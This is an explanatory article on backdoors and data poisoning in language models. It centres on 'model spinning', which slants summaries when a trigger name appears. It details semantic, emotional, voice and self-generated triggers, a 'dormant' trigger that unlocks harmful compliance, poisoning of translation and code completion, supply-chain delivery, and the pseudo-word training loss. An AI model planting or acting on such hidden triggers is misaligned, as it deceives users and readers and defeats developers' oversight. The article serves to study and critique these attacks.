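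An attack on public opinion needs a semantic trigger. Suppose an attacker wants a summarisation model to favour a politician. Journalists write the articles, and readers or websites run them through the model, so the attacker controls neither step. If the trigger were "Quartz ledger:", the attacker would have to get that phrase into every article about the politician. The politician's name can serve as the trigger because it is already in those articles and is missing from most others. In their 2021 paper on model spinning, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore require a spun model to work on news articles that the attacker neither wrote nor modified.

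A semantic trigger is hard to notice because nothing in the input is out of place. However, the attacker gives up control over when the backdoor activates, because anyone can set it off. That includes testers, who can guess a politician's name much more easily than an arbitrary phrase.

### The emotional tone of a message

The tone of a message can also act as a trigger. Liu and colleagues used a language model to rewrite 364 of about 36,400 training instructions in an emotional style without changing the task, and paired each one with the attacker's fixed sentence. They tried hostile, cold, enthusiastic and humble tones. For example, a polite request to correct a sentence became an impatient demand. The rewrites had no word in common, so a defender couldn't block the trigger with a list of banned words.

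An ordinary user who loses patience with a chatbot could activate this backdoor, so the attacker would not need access to the conversation. It is unclear how often this would happen. The emotional test messages were rewrites rather than complaints from real users, and many of the hostile ones rely on swearing, capital letters and repeated exclamation marks.

### The identity of the speaker

Most earlier attacks on speech models required the attacker to add something to the audio, such as an ultrasonic signal or birdsong. Some researchers used a particular person's voice as the trigger, but the attacker had to convert each recording into that voice. Krčo and colleagues removed this step with a backdoor that activates when the target speaks normally.

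Their main target was the actor Judi Dench. They used two minutes of real recordings and 18 minutes of speech generated with a clone of her voice. They trained the model first to tell speakers apart, then to produce the payload for her and normal transcripts for everyone else. The 90.2% success rate on Whisper-medium was for her voice. The attack also worked on four other actors, but much less reliably, with an average success rate between 50% and 68%. When the researchers limited the audio to telephone frequencies, success on Dench's voice fell to 53%.

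A low success rate can still be dangerous if one activation is enough. In another experiment, the backdoored model added a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to the transcripts of 93% of Dench's recordings. The researchers gave these transcripts to AI agents that had no backdoor and could make transfers in a simulated bank. The agents made the transfer in 48% to 82% of cases, depending on the agent. The victim is the person whose voice is the trigger. Someone who read the transcript might notice the added request but could not tell what had caused it, because a transcript does not record what a voice sounds like.

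### Text that the model produced itself

In a conversation, a language model's input includes its own earlier replies. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) used this to put the trigger, the word "dormant", in a reply, so that it never appears in a user's message. The attacker first asks a harmless question, such as one about volcanoes, that is likely to produce the word in the reply, and then makes a harmful request that the model would normally refuse. If the earlier reply contains "dormant", the model complies.

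The trigger word has to be rare in ordinary conversation but easy to elicit. "Dormant" can come up in questions about volcanoes, bank accounts or biology. "Petrichor", the smell of rain on dry ground, is rarer, but a model is hard to steer into saying it without an obvious hint. "Penguin" limits the attacker to one topic.

When 5% of the training examples contained the backdoor, the attack success rate on the four models tested was between 84% and 100%, counting only conversations in which the word appeared. The word appeared in 22% to 60% of attempts. For Gemma, it appeared in 22% of attempts and the attack always worked when it did, so the overall success rate was 22%. For Llama 2, the word appeared in 60% of attempts and the attack worked in 93.75% of those, so the overall rate was about 56%.

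Zhang and colleagues treat the higher figures as the overall success rate, arguing that a real attacker can choose better questions. In a test with five hand-picked questions, the word appeared every time. That test covered only the first step of the attack, but it makes their argument plausible.

In this attack, the person who asks the first question gets the model to write the trigger word. An ordinary user could also do this by accident, but nothing unusual would happen unless they then asked for something harmful.

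### How precise are triggers?

A precise trigger does not activate the backdoor on near misses, which are inputs that resemble triggered ones but lack the trigger.

Adding words to a trigger makes accidental activation less likely. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tests backdoors in agents, using combinations of one to five words as triggers. A one-word trigger activated the backdoor on about 1% of 5,000 general-purpose requests. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 0.3% with two words, and to 0.1% with four or five. The attack success rate stayed above 94% for every trigger length. Even at 0.1%, a service that handles a million requests a day would have about 1,000 accidental activations daily. General-purpose requests are also an easier test than requests that nearly match the trigger, since most of them look nothing like it.

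The emotional trigger had mixed results on near misses. Liu and colleagues took emotional requests and rewrote them in a calm tone, and none of these set off the backdoor. They also added features of emotional writing to neutral requests:

- Capital letters activated it on 3.4% of requests.
- Repeated punctuation activated it on 5.8%.
- Emoji activated it on 31.0%.
- All three together activated it on 45.3%.

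The full emotional rewrites had an attack success rate of 98.4%, which fell only to 93.1% when the researchers removed the emoji and normalised the capitals and punctuation, so the model does respond to tone. Liu and colleagues also conclude that these surface features alone cannot trigger the backdoor, but their own results show a 45.3% success rate for them. A cheerful user who likes emoji would therefore trigger it fairly often.

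The speaker trigger is more precise for some targets than others. Krčo and colleagues tested Whisper-medium on the 16 voices most similar to each target. The backdoor for Naomi Watts activated on 10.9% of these recordings, from ten of the 16 speakers, while the one for Michael Sheen almost never activated on anyone else. In a larger version of Whisper, the backdoor for Judi Dench activated more reliably on her voice (99.5%), but also more often on similar voices (7.2%, compared with 2.8% in Whisper-medium).

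The closest near miss for the "dormant" backdoor is a conversation in which the attacker asks a suitable question but the reply does not contain the word. After such conversations, at the 5% poisoning rate, three of the models refused 89% to 100% of harmful requests. Gemma refused 83%, compared with 99% after an unrelated conversation, which suggests that it had partly learned to respond to the subject of the conversation as well as to the word. The word should rarely appear by accident, since it occurs in about one in 500 exchanges in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

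Attackers can make a trigger more precise by adding near misses with correct outputs to the training data. The TrojAI team put triggers on images from the wrong class and kept the correct labels, so that the model learned to misclassify only one kind of object. They also made triggers that worked only in one colour or in one part of the image. Zhang and colleagues paired every poisoned conversation with an almost identical one in which "dormant" was missing and the model refused. Liu and colleagues' training method does not add calm messages with emoji, which may be why emoji alone activated their backdoor so often.

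## How does model spinning differ from earlier backdoors?

Earlier attacks on text generators were usually less subtle than model spinning. The attacker chose a word or phrase in advance, and the model produced it whenever the trigger appeared, whatever the rest of the text was about.

### Attacks on translation

A translation model can learn to mistranslate one phrase while translating everything else correctly. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020), Wallace, Zhao and colleagues made a German-to-English model translate "iced coffee" as "hot coffee". They wrote sentence pairs in which the German mentioned iced coffee and the English mentioned hot coffee, and added them to about 160,000 normal pairs. They tested the model on 36 new sentences and counted a success only when the exact phrase "hot coffee" appeared. With more than 30 poisoned pairs, the phrase appeared in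 all 36 translations.

A developer who suspected this attack could search the training data for "iced coffee" and find the poisoned pairs. The researchers therefore also tried pairs that contained neither "iced" nor "hot". They used a program to adjust the wording of these pairs so that training on them would still push the model towards the mistranslation. With 150 of these pairs, the attack worked on more than 40% of the test sentences.

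*A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that made a model translate the German for "help refugees" as "stop refugees". The model still translated "help" and "refugees" correctly when they appeared separately, so a tester who tried each word alone would find nothing wrong. With 32 poisoned pairs in a training set of 200,000, the attack succeeded at least 65% of the time.

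The attacker doesn't need access to the training set, because developers collect much of their data from the web. Xu and colleagues put poisoned sentences into copies of German and English news pages from the UN Refugee Agency. They then ran a program that developers use to extract translations from websites, and it accepted 35% of the poisoned sentence pairs, compared with 42% of ordinary ones.

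They also suggested adding a word to a name, so that "President X" becomes "incompetent President X". The political purpose is the same as in spinning, but the method is much cruder because "incompetent" would appear even in a sentence about the president's birthday.

*Putting words into the system's mouth* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) tested attacks of this kind with an attacker who can publish only English text. The attacks exploit back-translation, a common way to enlarge a training set. The developer uses a second model to translate English sentences into German, then trains the main model to translate the German back into the original English.

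Suppose an attacker publishes English sentences that call Albert Einstein a "reprobate". The second model usually translates the insult into German, so the main model only learns how to translate "reprobate". But translation models sometimes skip words, and if the German version leaves out the insult, the main model learns to add it when translating sentences that merely mention Einstein.

Wang and colleagues tested this with 1,024 poisoned sentences in a fairly small training set. When they used only sentences that had lost the added word in back-translation, the model called Van Gogh a "madman" in 93% of cases and the earth "flat" in 40%. When they did not select sentences this way, the figures were 92% and 3%.

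The difference probably comes from how common the words are. "Van Gogh" appeared only 14 times in the clean training data, while "earth" appeared 342 times, and each normal use of "earth" taught the model to leave out "flat". Xu and colleagues call this competition between the correct and malicious translations a collision, and the attacker needs more poisoned examples to succeed when it occurs. Collisions happen because the attacker wants an output that is wrong under the translation task.

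### Attacks on code and text completion

Code completion tools suggest the next piece of code as a programmer types. In *You Autocomplete Me* (2020), Schuster, Song and colleagues made these tools recommend ECB, an insecure encryption setting. ECB encrypts each block of data separately, so identical blocks still look identical after encryption and can reveal patterns in the data.

The trigger was the point in a program where the programmer chooses an encryption mode. In a tool based on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, the probability that ECB was the top suggestion rose from 0% to 100%. The researchers could also aim the attack at a single project by linking the backdoor to text in that project's files. In one such attack, ECB became the top suggestion 73% of the time in the chosen project and almost never elsewhere.

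The suggestion to use ECB isn't obviously wrong, because the program still runs and some programmers choose ECB on their own. The attack therefore already relied on a harmful output looking acceptable. But the attacker had to choose the exact suggestion before training, and the model gave the same one in every program.

*Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a backdoor that made GPT-2 insult its readers. Given a sentence about eye damage after solar eclipses, the model normally continued with more text on the subject. If the prompt also included a sentence containing the trigger words, the model began with an insult unrelated to the topic and then went back to eclipses.

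Unlike the translation attacks, this one had no single fixed phrase. The researchers drew on 1,600 toxic sentences for the training data, and counted the attack as successful if a toxicity classifier flagged any sentence in the output. It succeeded 74% to 97% of the time, depending on the trigger words and how much of the model the user had retrained. Human raters judged 93% of the flagged outputs to be toxic, and 2% of the others.

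### The definition of model spinning

A spun model does its main task on every input, and when the input contains the trigger, its output also passes a test that the attacker chose. For example, a spun summarisation model writes ordinary summaries of most articles but positive summaries of articles that mention a certain politician. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call this a meta-backdoor. They define the attacker's test as a predicate, a function that gives a yes-or-no answer:

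t*_meta: Y → {0, 1}

Here Y is the set of all outputs the model could produce. The predicate equals 1 for outputs that pass the test and 0 for all others.

Ordinary backdoors fit this definition too, but their tests are trivial. In the attack on road signs, the predicate is 1 only if the label is "speed limit". In the coffee attack, it is 1 only if the translation contains "hot coffee". A huge number of different summaries can pass a test for spin, so the attacker uses a classifier to apply it. Besides positive and negative sentiment, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested for toxic language, for insults, and for whether the text supports a given statement.

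The attacker therefore never has to specify what the model should write. Because this leaves no target text to train on, model spinning required a new training method.

### Tasks with many acceptable outputs

Spinning is possible only if a task allows more than one acceptable output for the same input. The model must produce an output that is acceptable to the user and also passes the attacker's test.

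For a photograph of a stop sign, A(x) contains only "stop" and M contains only "speed limit". The sets don't overlap, so the attack can succeed only if the classifier mislabels the photograph. If the photograph shows a speed-limit sign, the two sets are identical and the backdoor changes nothing. The same applies to any task with one right answer.

For a news article the sets can overlap, because some acceptable summaries are more positive than others. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov illustrate this with a BBC article about a lion that had escaped from the Karoo National Park in South Africa. The article also mentions that a lion at another park, near Johannesburg, had killed a tourist the week before. Different models summarised it as follows:

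- The original model wrote a neutral summary, in which a three-year-old lion had escaped from the park.
- A model with positive spin wrote, "A badass lion has escaped from the Karoo National Park in South Africa."
- A model with negative spin also reported the escape, but added that it came "a week after a woman was mauled by a lion".

The negative summary best illustrates the argument. A human editor could have written it, and both of its facts are in the article. But putting those facts together makes the escape more alarming, and some readers will assume the same lion was responsible. The positive summary is less convincing, since a news organisation would hardly call a lion "badass", but it still gets the main fact right.

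Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov treat spin as a form of propaganda, meaning biased speech that may be true or false. It often works through details other than a sentence's main point. A reader who wants to dispute the positive summary would probably ask whether the lion escaped, and could easily overlook the praise.

In 2020, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, who later introduced model spinning, wrote that the main task and the backdoor task conflict on triggered inputs "by definition", so a naturally occurring trigger has to be uncommon. Model spinning changes that assumption, because a spun model could in principle slant half of its summaries and still perform the main task on all of them. But a common trigger would give people more chances to notice the pattern.

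The overlap between the two sets can also be small or empty. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov acknowledge that some texts are so negative that no summary can be both coherent and positive. Translation leaves less room than summarisation, because the translator has to keep everything in the original, and changing one word can alter the meaning of a short sentence. Wallace and colleagues describe translation as close to a one-to-one mapping between inputs and outputs. Spinning should therefore work best on tasks that involve choosing what to leave out.

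Another weakness is that the predicate depends only on the output, so it doesn't establish whom the praise is for. If a politician loses an election, a summary that celebrates the winner could pass a test for positive sentiment. *Spinning Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Meta-Backdoors* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2021), the first version of the work, gives examples of this problem. The trigger was "Twitter", which replaced a random word in each article. None of the four triggered summaries in the paper mentions Twitter, and the one about a lion praises the lion. An attacker who wants to help a particular person would need a test for opinions about that person.

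### Comparison with earlier attacks

The table compares spinning with attacks that change a label and attacks that insert a chosen word or phrase.

| | Changed label | Fixed output | Spinning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output when the trigger is present | One chosen label, such as "speed limit" | A chosen word or phrase, such as "hot coffee" | Any text that passes the attacker's test, such as a positive summary |
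| Is the output correct? | No, unless the chosen label happens to be right | Usually not, though insecure code may run normally | It can be, but the attack doesn't guarantee it |
| Who supplies the trigger? | The attacker, if it is a sticker; anyone, if it is a common feature or name | Usually an ordinary user who writes the phrase or code | Anyone who writes or submits text that mentions the name |
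| What must the attacker prepare? | Examples with the trigger and the chosen label | Examples that contain the chosen output | A classifier for the slant, and a way to train the model against it |
| What can a defender check? | Whether the label is right | Whether the translation is right or the code is secure | Whether the output changes when a suspected name is present |

The boundary between fixed outputs and spinning is less sharp than it appears in the table. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe spinning as the first attack to exploit the fact that an input can have several plausible outputs, and they group the work of Wallace and colleagues with attacks that produce fixed text. That grouping fits the coffee attack, but Wallace and colleagues also ran an experiment that looks a lot like spinning.

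In that experiment, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on about 50,000 Reddit comments mixed with negative statements about the iPhone. They generated 100 continuations of the words "Apple iPhone" and had people judge how many were negative. The outputs varied, with one calling the iPhone "just not a very great device" and another mentioning criticism of its screen and price. With 150 poisoned examples that did not contain the trigger phrase, nearly 20% of the continuations were negative.

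Zhang and colleagues also anticipated part of the definition. They judged their attack's success by a property of the output, and described the attacker's goal as a function that scores how well the output satisfies that property. This function is close to the predicate that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov introduced a year later.

Spinning still differs from these attacks in two ways. The model's output has to stay faithful to a source text, whereas the iPhone model could write any continuation of a two-word prompt. The attacker also doesn't need examples of the desired output. Wallace and colleagues had to write 100 negative statements about the iPhone, and Zhang and colleagues needed a collection of insults.

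Some of the spun outputs are closer to fixed text than the theory implies. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov contrast their method with attacks that insert fixed positive words, but in two short passages from their spun GPT-2, the word "fantastic" appears seven times, in phrases such as "fantastic protection measures" and "fantastic food on the Clyde". The model seems to have learned to use, wherever possible, a word that the sentiment classifier scored highly. The summaries are more varied, perhaps because an article gives the model more material to draw on.

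### Are spun summaries accurate?

The evidence that spun summaries remain accurate comes mostly from ROUGE, a set of scores that measure how many words or phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts single words. If two summaries have a and b words and share s of them, the score is

ROUGE-1 = 2s / (a + b)

usually multiplied by 100. The human summary of the lion article has 20 words, counting "Africa's" as two. A model that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had trained to produce insults wrote, "A lazy lion has escaped from a national park in South Africa." This has 12 words and shares nine with the human summary, so its score is 2 × 9 / (12 + 20), or about 56.

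The word "lazy" isn't in the human summary, so the model could replace it with any other word that isn't there and get the same score. It could call the lion "tame", although a park official says in the article that it isn't.

The published summaries of the lion article show how little the score has to do with accuracy:

| Model | Distinctive part of the summary | ROUGE-1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
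| Original | Places the park in the north-east of South Africa | 47.6 | Wrong, since the park is in the Western Cape |
| Positive spin | "badass lion" | 48.5 | An opinion that isn't in the article |
| Negative spin | A lion had mauled a woman a week earlier | 42.9 | Accurate, but could mislead |
| Insult | "lazy lion" | 56.2 | Nothing in the article supports it |
| "Success" spin | Park officials are reporting "a success story" | 52.4 | Wrong, since the lion was still missing |
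| "Disaster" spin | The lion is "wrecking a tourist's life" | 50.0 | Wrong, since a different lion killed the tourist |

The summary with negative spin has the lowest score even though it uses only facts from the article, while the insult has the highest. These are only six summaries of one article, but the problem with ROUGE is general. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, by Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), reports a large study in which people checked machine-written summaries against their sources. Measures of whether the source logically supports the summary matched these human judgements better than standard scores such as ROUGE. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026) states the result more strongly, citing the study as evidence that ROUGE does not correlate with faithfulness to the source at all.

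Other published examples contain errors more serious than a mistake about a lion's character. In one, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had the model summarise an article about the tyre company Michelin buying a smaller firm, Blackcircles.com. The article doesn't give the price, and the model correctly described it as undisclosed when the trigger was absent. With the trigger, the summary said Michelin paid £1.5bn, which would be more than 50 times the smaller firm's annual sales of £28m.

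Another article describes an election campaign in West Lothian, a former mining area in Scotland. In the triggered summary, the area's main town is home to "some of the country's biggest employers", but the article describes closed mines and remnants of small industry. In the later version of the work, a positive summary of the same article places West Lothian on the River Clyde, a river the article never mentions.

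A summary of an article about floods in Germany comes closer to successful spin. At least 13 people had died across central Europe, but the triggered summary is about the rescue of four farmers. The rescue did happen, and choosing it over the deaths makes the story more hopeful. Even this summary gets the details wrong, with firefighters rescuing the farmers from their homes. In the article, a helicopter picks them up just before their tractor goes under water.

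These errors don't show that spinning makes summaries less accurate, because summarisation models of that period made many mistakes without any attack. The original model put the lion's park in the wrong part of the country. On the flood article, the spun model's summary included a made-up figure of 1,000 evacuated people even when the trigger was absent. Maynez and colleagues found invented content in the summaries of every model they tested. In *FEQA* (2020), people checked sentences from several summarisation models and found errors in more than half of those from two models trained on XSum, the collection of BBC articles that includes the lion story.

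Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov relied on overlap scores, so their results support the claim that spun summaries stay on topic and use similar words to human ones, but don't show that the spun summaries are correct. Finding out whether spinning makes summaries less accurate would require checking many of them against their sources, with and without the spin.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov write that spun text has to be plausible but "need not be true or even grammatically correct", since people share articles on social media without reading them. This is reasonable for an attacker who wants to spread propaganda, but it doesn't fit well with their argument that a spun model satisfies both the user and the attacker. A user who asks for a summary doesn't want it to contain an invented price. When a spun summary is false, the backdoor has caused an error, just as it does in a classifier, but the error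 is harder to find because someone has to read the article to notice it.

### Fine-tuning on slanted text

An attacker who wants biased text could also fine-tune a language model on many articles that already express the desired opinion. This is simpler than spinning but has two disadvantages, according to Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov. The model is biased in general, so a user might notice the slant on any topic, whereas a spun model behaves normally until the trigger appears. The attacker also needs a lot of suitable text, which may not exist for a new product or a little-known politician.

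For a summarisation model, the second problem is even harder. The attacker would need positive summaries of many different articles about the politician, including unfavourable ones. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argued that someone would have to write these by hand, because a program that could write them would already be the model the attacker was trying to build.

This argument was much stronger in 2021 than it is today. An ordinary chatbot can now write a favourable summary of most articles, so an attacker can easily produce thousands of examples and use them to poison a training set. A general bias is still different from one that depends on a trigger, but model spinning is no longer the only practical way to create a trigger-dependent bias for a new name.

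### How an attacker could use a spun model

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe two threats, one of which they call a platform attack. In it, the attacker runs the spun model and posts its output on social media. For example, an account could publish automatic summaries of the day's news and slant only those that mention a certain company. Social media companies try to detect bots, but they often tolerate accounts that openly publish automated news or sports summaries. The researchers call the business version "propaganda-as-a-service", in which someone builds models to order for customers who choose the name and the slant.

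A platform attack doesn't really need a backdoor. The attacker controls the model and has nobody to hide the trigger from, so they could ask an unmodified chatbot for slanted text whenever the company comes up. A spun model saves them from picking out the articles that mention the company, but a simple search for its name would do that too.

The backdoor is much more useful in a supply-chain attack, where the attacker passes the spun model or its output to someone who doesn't know about the spin. There are three ways to do this:

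- The attacker uses a spun model to write summaries, keeps those that are both slanted and similar to the human ones, and adds them to a public dataset. A developer who trains a clean model on the dataset may then teach it the same slant.
- The attacker spins a general language model before anyone has adapted it to a particular task. A developer downloads it and trains it to summarise.
- The attacker spins a finished summarisation model, and a developer downloads it and trains it further on their own articles.

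In the researchers' experiments, some of the slant survived in all three cases, though it was weaker than in the original spun model.

A newspaper that used such a model would publish the slanted summaries under its own name, and readers would have no reason to connect them with the attacker. The newspaper might not notice for a long time, because most summaries would be normal and each slanted one could pass for an editorial choice.

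## How is a spin trained into a model?

Someone who wants to train a spin into a summarisation model faces two obstacles. The first is the lack of slanted summaries to use as training examples.

The attacker does have a sentiment classifier, which can detect whether a finished summary is positive. They could try to use its output as a loss, but the second obstacle is that the classifier takes words as input, while a model in training produces only probabilities. The gradient cannot pass through the step that turns those probabilities into words.

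For example, suppose the model is partway through a sentence about a lion and gives "dangerous" a probability of 0.6, "famous" 0.3 and "the" 0.1. A program picks the most likely word, "dangerous". If training changed the first two probabilities to 0.59 and 0.31, the program would still pick "dangerous", and the classifier's output would be the same. The gradient is therefore zero, so it gives no direction for adjusting the weights. The output changes only when "famous" becomes more likely than "dangerous", and the change is abrupt.

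One way around this is reinforcement learning, in which a program generates whole sentences and raises the probability of those that score well. *Toward Controlled Generation of Text* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2017) notes that this kind of training tends to have high variance. One reason is that a single score for a whole sentence doesn't show which words raised or lowered it.

### Pseudo-words

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov left out the step of picking words and connected the classifier directly to the summarisation model's probabilities. They called this adversarial task stacking. It relies on embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model, and it has four steps:

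1. The summarisation model takes an article and produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary, at each position in the summary.
2. At each position, a program multiplies each token's probability by the classifier's embedding for that token and adds up the results. This weighted average is a pseudo-word.
3. The classifier takes the pseudo-words as input and outputs a probability for the label the attacker wants, such as "positive". The loss is small when this probability is high.
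4. The gradient passes back through the classifier and the pseudo-words to the summarisation model, and the training program adjusts that model's weights.

In symbols, the classifier's output is

φ(σ(θ(x)) × W)

where θ(x) is the summarisation model's logits for the article x, σ is the softmax function, W is the classifier's table of embeddings and φ is the rest of the classifier. Every step is smooth, so a small change in the probabilities makes a small change in the result.

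The classifier's own weights stay frozen. Otherwise, training could lower the loss by teaching the classifier to call everything positive.

The same method works with the other tests, such as whether a text supports a given statement. For that test, the researchers converted the statement, "success", into an embedding and added it after the pseudo-words.

The pseudo-words probably don't form a sentence the model would write by itself. Developers usually train these models with teacher forcing. In this method, described in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), the model predicts each word of a human-written summary from the summary's earlier words. If the spun models learned this way, each pseudo-word is a blend of possible next words after a human-written passage.

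### An example with one word

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but one is enough to show how this works. Suppose the number measures sentiment, and is −1 for "dangerous", +1 for "famous" and 0 for "the". With the probabilities above, the pseudo-word is

0.6 × (−1) + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = −0.3

If training changes the probabilities to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, it becomes

0.4 × (−1) + 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = +0.1

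The pseudo-word is now slightly positive, and "famous" is now the most likely word.

The gradient determines which words become more likely. Let m be the value of the pseudo-word, and let pᵢ and vᵢ be the probability and sentiment of token i. A small increase in the token's logit changes m at the rate

pᵢ · (vᵢ − m)

At the start, m is −0.3, so the rate is −0.42 for "dangerous", +0.39 for "famous" and +0.03 for "the". To make the pseudo-word more positive, training lowers the logit for "dangerous" and raises the other two, mainly "famous".

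The rate also depends on how likely the word already is. If "fantastic" has a sentiment of +1 but a probability of only 0.001, its rate is about 0.0013, 300 times smaller than the rate for "famous". Training therefore favours positive words that already fit the sentence, which helps the summary stay on topic.

But small changes add up over many training steps, and the push on a rare positive word gets stronger as the word becomes more likely. This may be why the spun GPT-2 repeated "fantastic" so often.

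### How well do pseudo-words stand in for real words?

Hu and colleagues had already used the averaging behind pseudo-words in 2017 to train a model to write sentences with a chosen sentiment or tense. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov presented pseudo-words as a new technique, but the new part was using the averaging to plant a backdoor, so that the classifier's influence depends on a trigger.

A pseudo-word can be misleading because the classifier learned from real words, not blends. If "dangerous" and "famous" each had a probability of 0.5, the pseudo-word in the example would be 0, the same as "the". The classifier would treat the position as neutral, even though the finished summary would have either a positive or a negative word there.

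Hu and colleagues reduced this problem by gradually lowering the temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax. A lower temperature gives the most likely word a larger share of the probability. In the lion example, halving the temperature changes the probabilities from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. This moves the pseudo-word from −0.3 to −0.59, closer to the real word "dangerous". But if the temperature is too low, the gradient almost disappears again. *Plug and Play with Prompts* (2024) also uses a low temperature, in a method that adjusts a model's prompt instead of its weights. The formula for model spinning uses the probabilities without this adjustment.

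In *Content preserving text generation with attribute controls*, Logeswaran, Lee and Bengio (2018) rejected blended words for their own system. They argued that a model trained on blends behaves differently when it produces real words, and that the approximation gets worse as the vocabulary grows. The spinning experiments used a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

More recent evidence suggests that blends are imperfect but useful. In *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment*, Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues (2026) used them for a harmless purpose, to steer chatbots towards replies that a scoring model rated highly. The chatbots were diffusion language models, which fill in blanks across a text instead of writing from left to right. On one set of prompts, the best of four replies averaged 0.18 without steering and 2.19 with blended words. A method that moved the blend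 closer to a real word wherever the chatbot's prediction was uncertain reached 3.07. When the chatbots chose words more randomly, the two steering methods did about equally well.

### Making articles that contain the trigger

The attacker also needs articles that mention the trigger. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov made them by copying every article in the training set and putting the trigger into each copy.

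The first version of the work replaced a random word in each article with the trigger and left the human summary unchanged. This often makes the article ungrammatical. It also teaches the model to leave the trigger out of its summaries, because the trigger never appears in the training summaries. An attacker who wants to promote a politician would get positive summaries that don't mention the politician. This probably explains why the published summaries from that version never mention the trigger.

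In the later version, a program looks for names that appear in both the article and its summary, picks one at random, and replaces it with the trigger everywhere in both. For example, if an article reports that Michelin has bought a smaller company, the altered article and summary would both name the attacker's chosen company as the buyer. The text still makes sense, and the model learns to mention the trigger where a name belongs.

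The new summary is no more positive than the original, since only the name has changed. The slant comes entirely from the classifier.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov compared the two methods using BART, a summarisation model with 140 million parameters. The classifier rated 65.3% of the triggered summaries as positive with name replacement and 60.5% with random replacement, compared with 41.2% for the original model. ROUGE-1 was almost the same for the two methods, at 40.2 and 40.5 respectively. Name replacement improves sentiment slightly more than random replacement, but the stronger reason to use it is that the summaries can then mention the trigger. The researchers did not report how often this happens.

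The researchers used random replacement for translation because the article and its translation are in different languages, so a simple search for shared names doesn't work. An attacker could insert a translation of the trigger instead, but the researchers did not try this.

### The four parts of the loss

If training used only the classifier's loss, the model could ignore the article and produce any string of positive words. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore combined four losses:

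ℓ = α·L_main(x, y) + (1 − α)·L_meta(x*, z) + (1/c)·[α·L_main(x*, ỹ) + (1 − α)·L_meta(x, z̄)]

Here x is an ordinary article and y is its human summary. The copy with the trigger is x*, and its summary is ỹ. The attacker wants the label z, such as "positive", and z̄ is the opposite label. L_main measures how well the model predicts the human summary, and L_meta is the classifier's loss.

| Part of the loss | Purpose | Likely result without it |
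|---|---|---|
| L_main(x, y) | Keeps ordinary summaries good | Ordinary summaries get worse, and users notice |
| L_meta(x*, z) | Adds the slant when the trigger is present | The model has no spin |
| L_main(x*, ỹ) | Keeps triggered summaries close to the article | Triggered summaries turn into meaningless positive text |
| L_meta(x, z̄) | Pushes ordinary summaries away from the slant | The slant may spread to ordinary summaries |

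The number α sets the balance between summarising and slanting. The researchers chose it by hand for some models and used the automatic balancing method from their 2020 attack for summarisation. Dividing by c weakens the last two losses, which are called compensatory. For GPT-2, α = 0.9 and c = 4, which gives the four losses weights of 0.9, 0.1, 0.225 and 0.025.

On a triggered article, reducing either the second or the third loss often increases the other. Suppose the human summary calls the lion "dangerous", and training lowers the probability of that word from 0.6 to 0.4, as in the earlier example. The main loss for that word, −log p, rises from 0.51 to 0.92. If the classifier computes the probability of "positive" from the pseudo-word m as 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), its loss falls from 0.85 to 0.64.

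Whether training makes this change depends on c. With α = 0.5 and c = 1, both losses have a weight of 0.5, so the total rises by about 0.10 and training pushes the model away from the change. With c = 4, the weight of the main loss falls to 0.125, so the total falls by about 0.05 and training pushes the model towards the change. If the human summary had used "famous" instead, the same change would have lowered both losses. The slant therefore tends to appear where it reduces accuracy little or not at all.

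### What happens without the compensatory losses?

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested different values of c, including infinity, which removes both compensatory losses. The table shows their results with automatic balancing. The original model had a ROUGE-1 score of 41.7, and the classifier rated 41.2% of its summaries as positive.

| c | ROUGE-1, no trigger | ROUGE-1, trigger | Positive, no trigger | Positive, trigger |
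|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.1 | 41.7 | 21.7% | 43.1% |
| 2 | 41.6 | 40.9 | 32.8% | 55.5% |
| 4 | 41.9 | 40.2 | 40.3% | 65.3% |
| 8 | 41.9 | 40.5 | 41.0% | 55.8% |
| 16 | 41.7 | 39.9 | 40.9% | 58.6% |
| Infinity | 41.5 | 1.8 | 40.8% | 99.5% |

When the model was trained without the compensatory losses, the classifier rated almost all of its triggered summaries positive, but they shared almost no words with the human-written ones. The same happened for every fixed value of α tested, with ROUGE-1 between 0.0 and 0.2 and at least 99.8% of the summaries rated positive. A high classifier score is therefore not enough to show that a spin works. Summaries without the trigger were still normal.

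Even with the compensatory losses, a milder form of the same failure can occur. In the first version of the work, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov reported that their models sometimes wrote strings of positive words unrelated to the article.

When c is 1, the model has a different problem, because its ordinary summaries become more negative while its triggered ones are barely more positive than the original model's. Its triggered summaries are 21 points more likely to be positive than its ordinary ones, but nearly all of that gap comes from the change in the ordinary ones. The fourth loss causes this change by rewarding the model for negative summaries of ordinary articles.

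The attack may not need the fourth loss. When the researchers removed both compensatory losses, the slant did not spread to ordinary summaries. They also had to leave out the fourth loss when they trained models to write toxic summaries, because the toxicity classifier had no "non-toxic" label. The toxicity score for ordinary summaries stayed at 31.3%, the same as for the original model, while the score for triggered summaries rose to 48.9%. The third loss is probably essential, because nothing else ties a triggered summary to its article.

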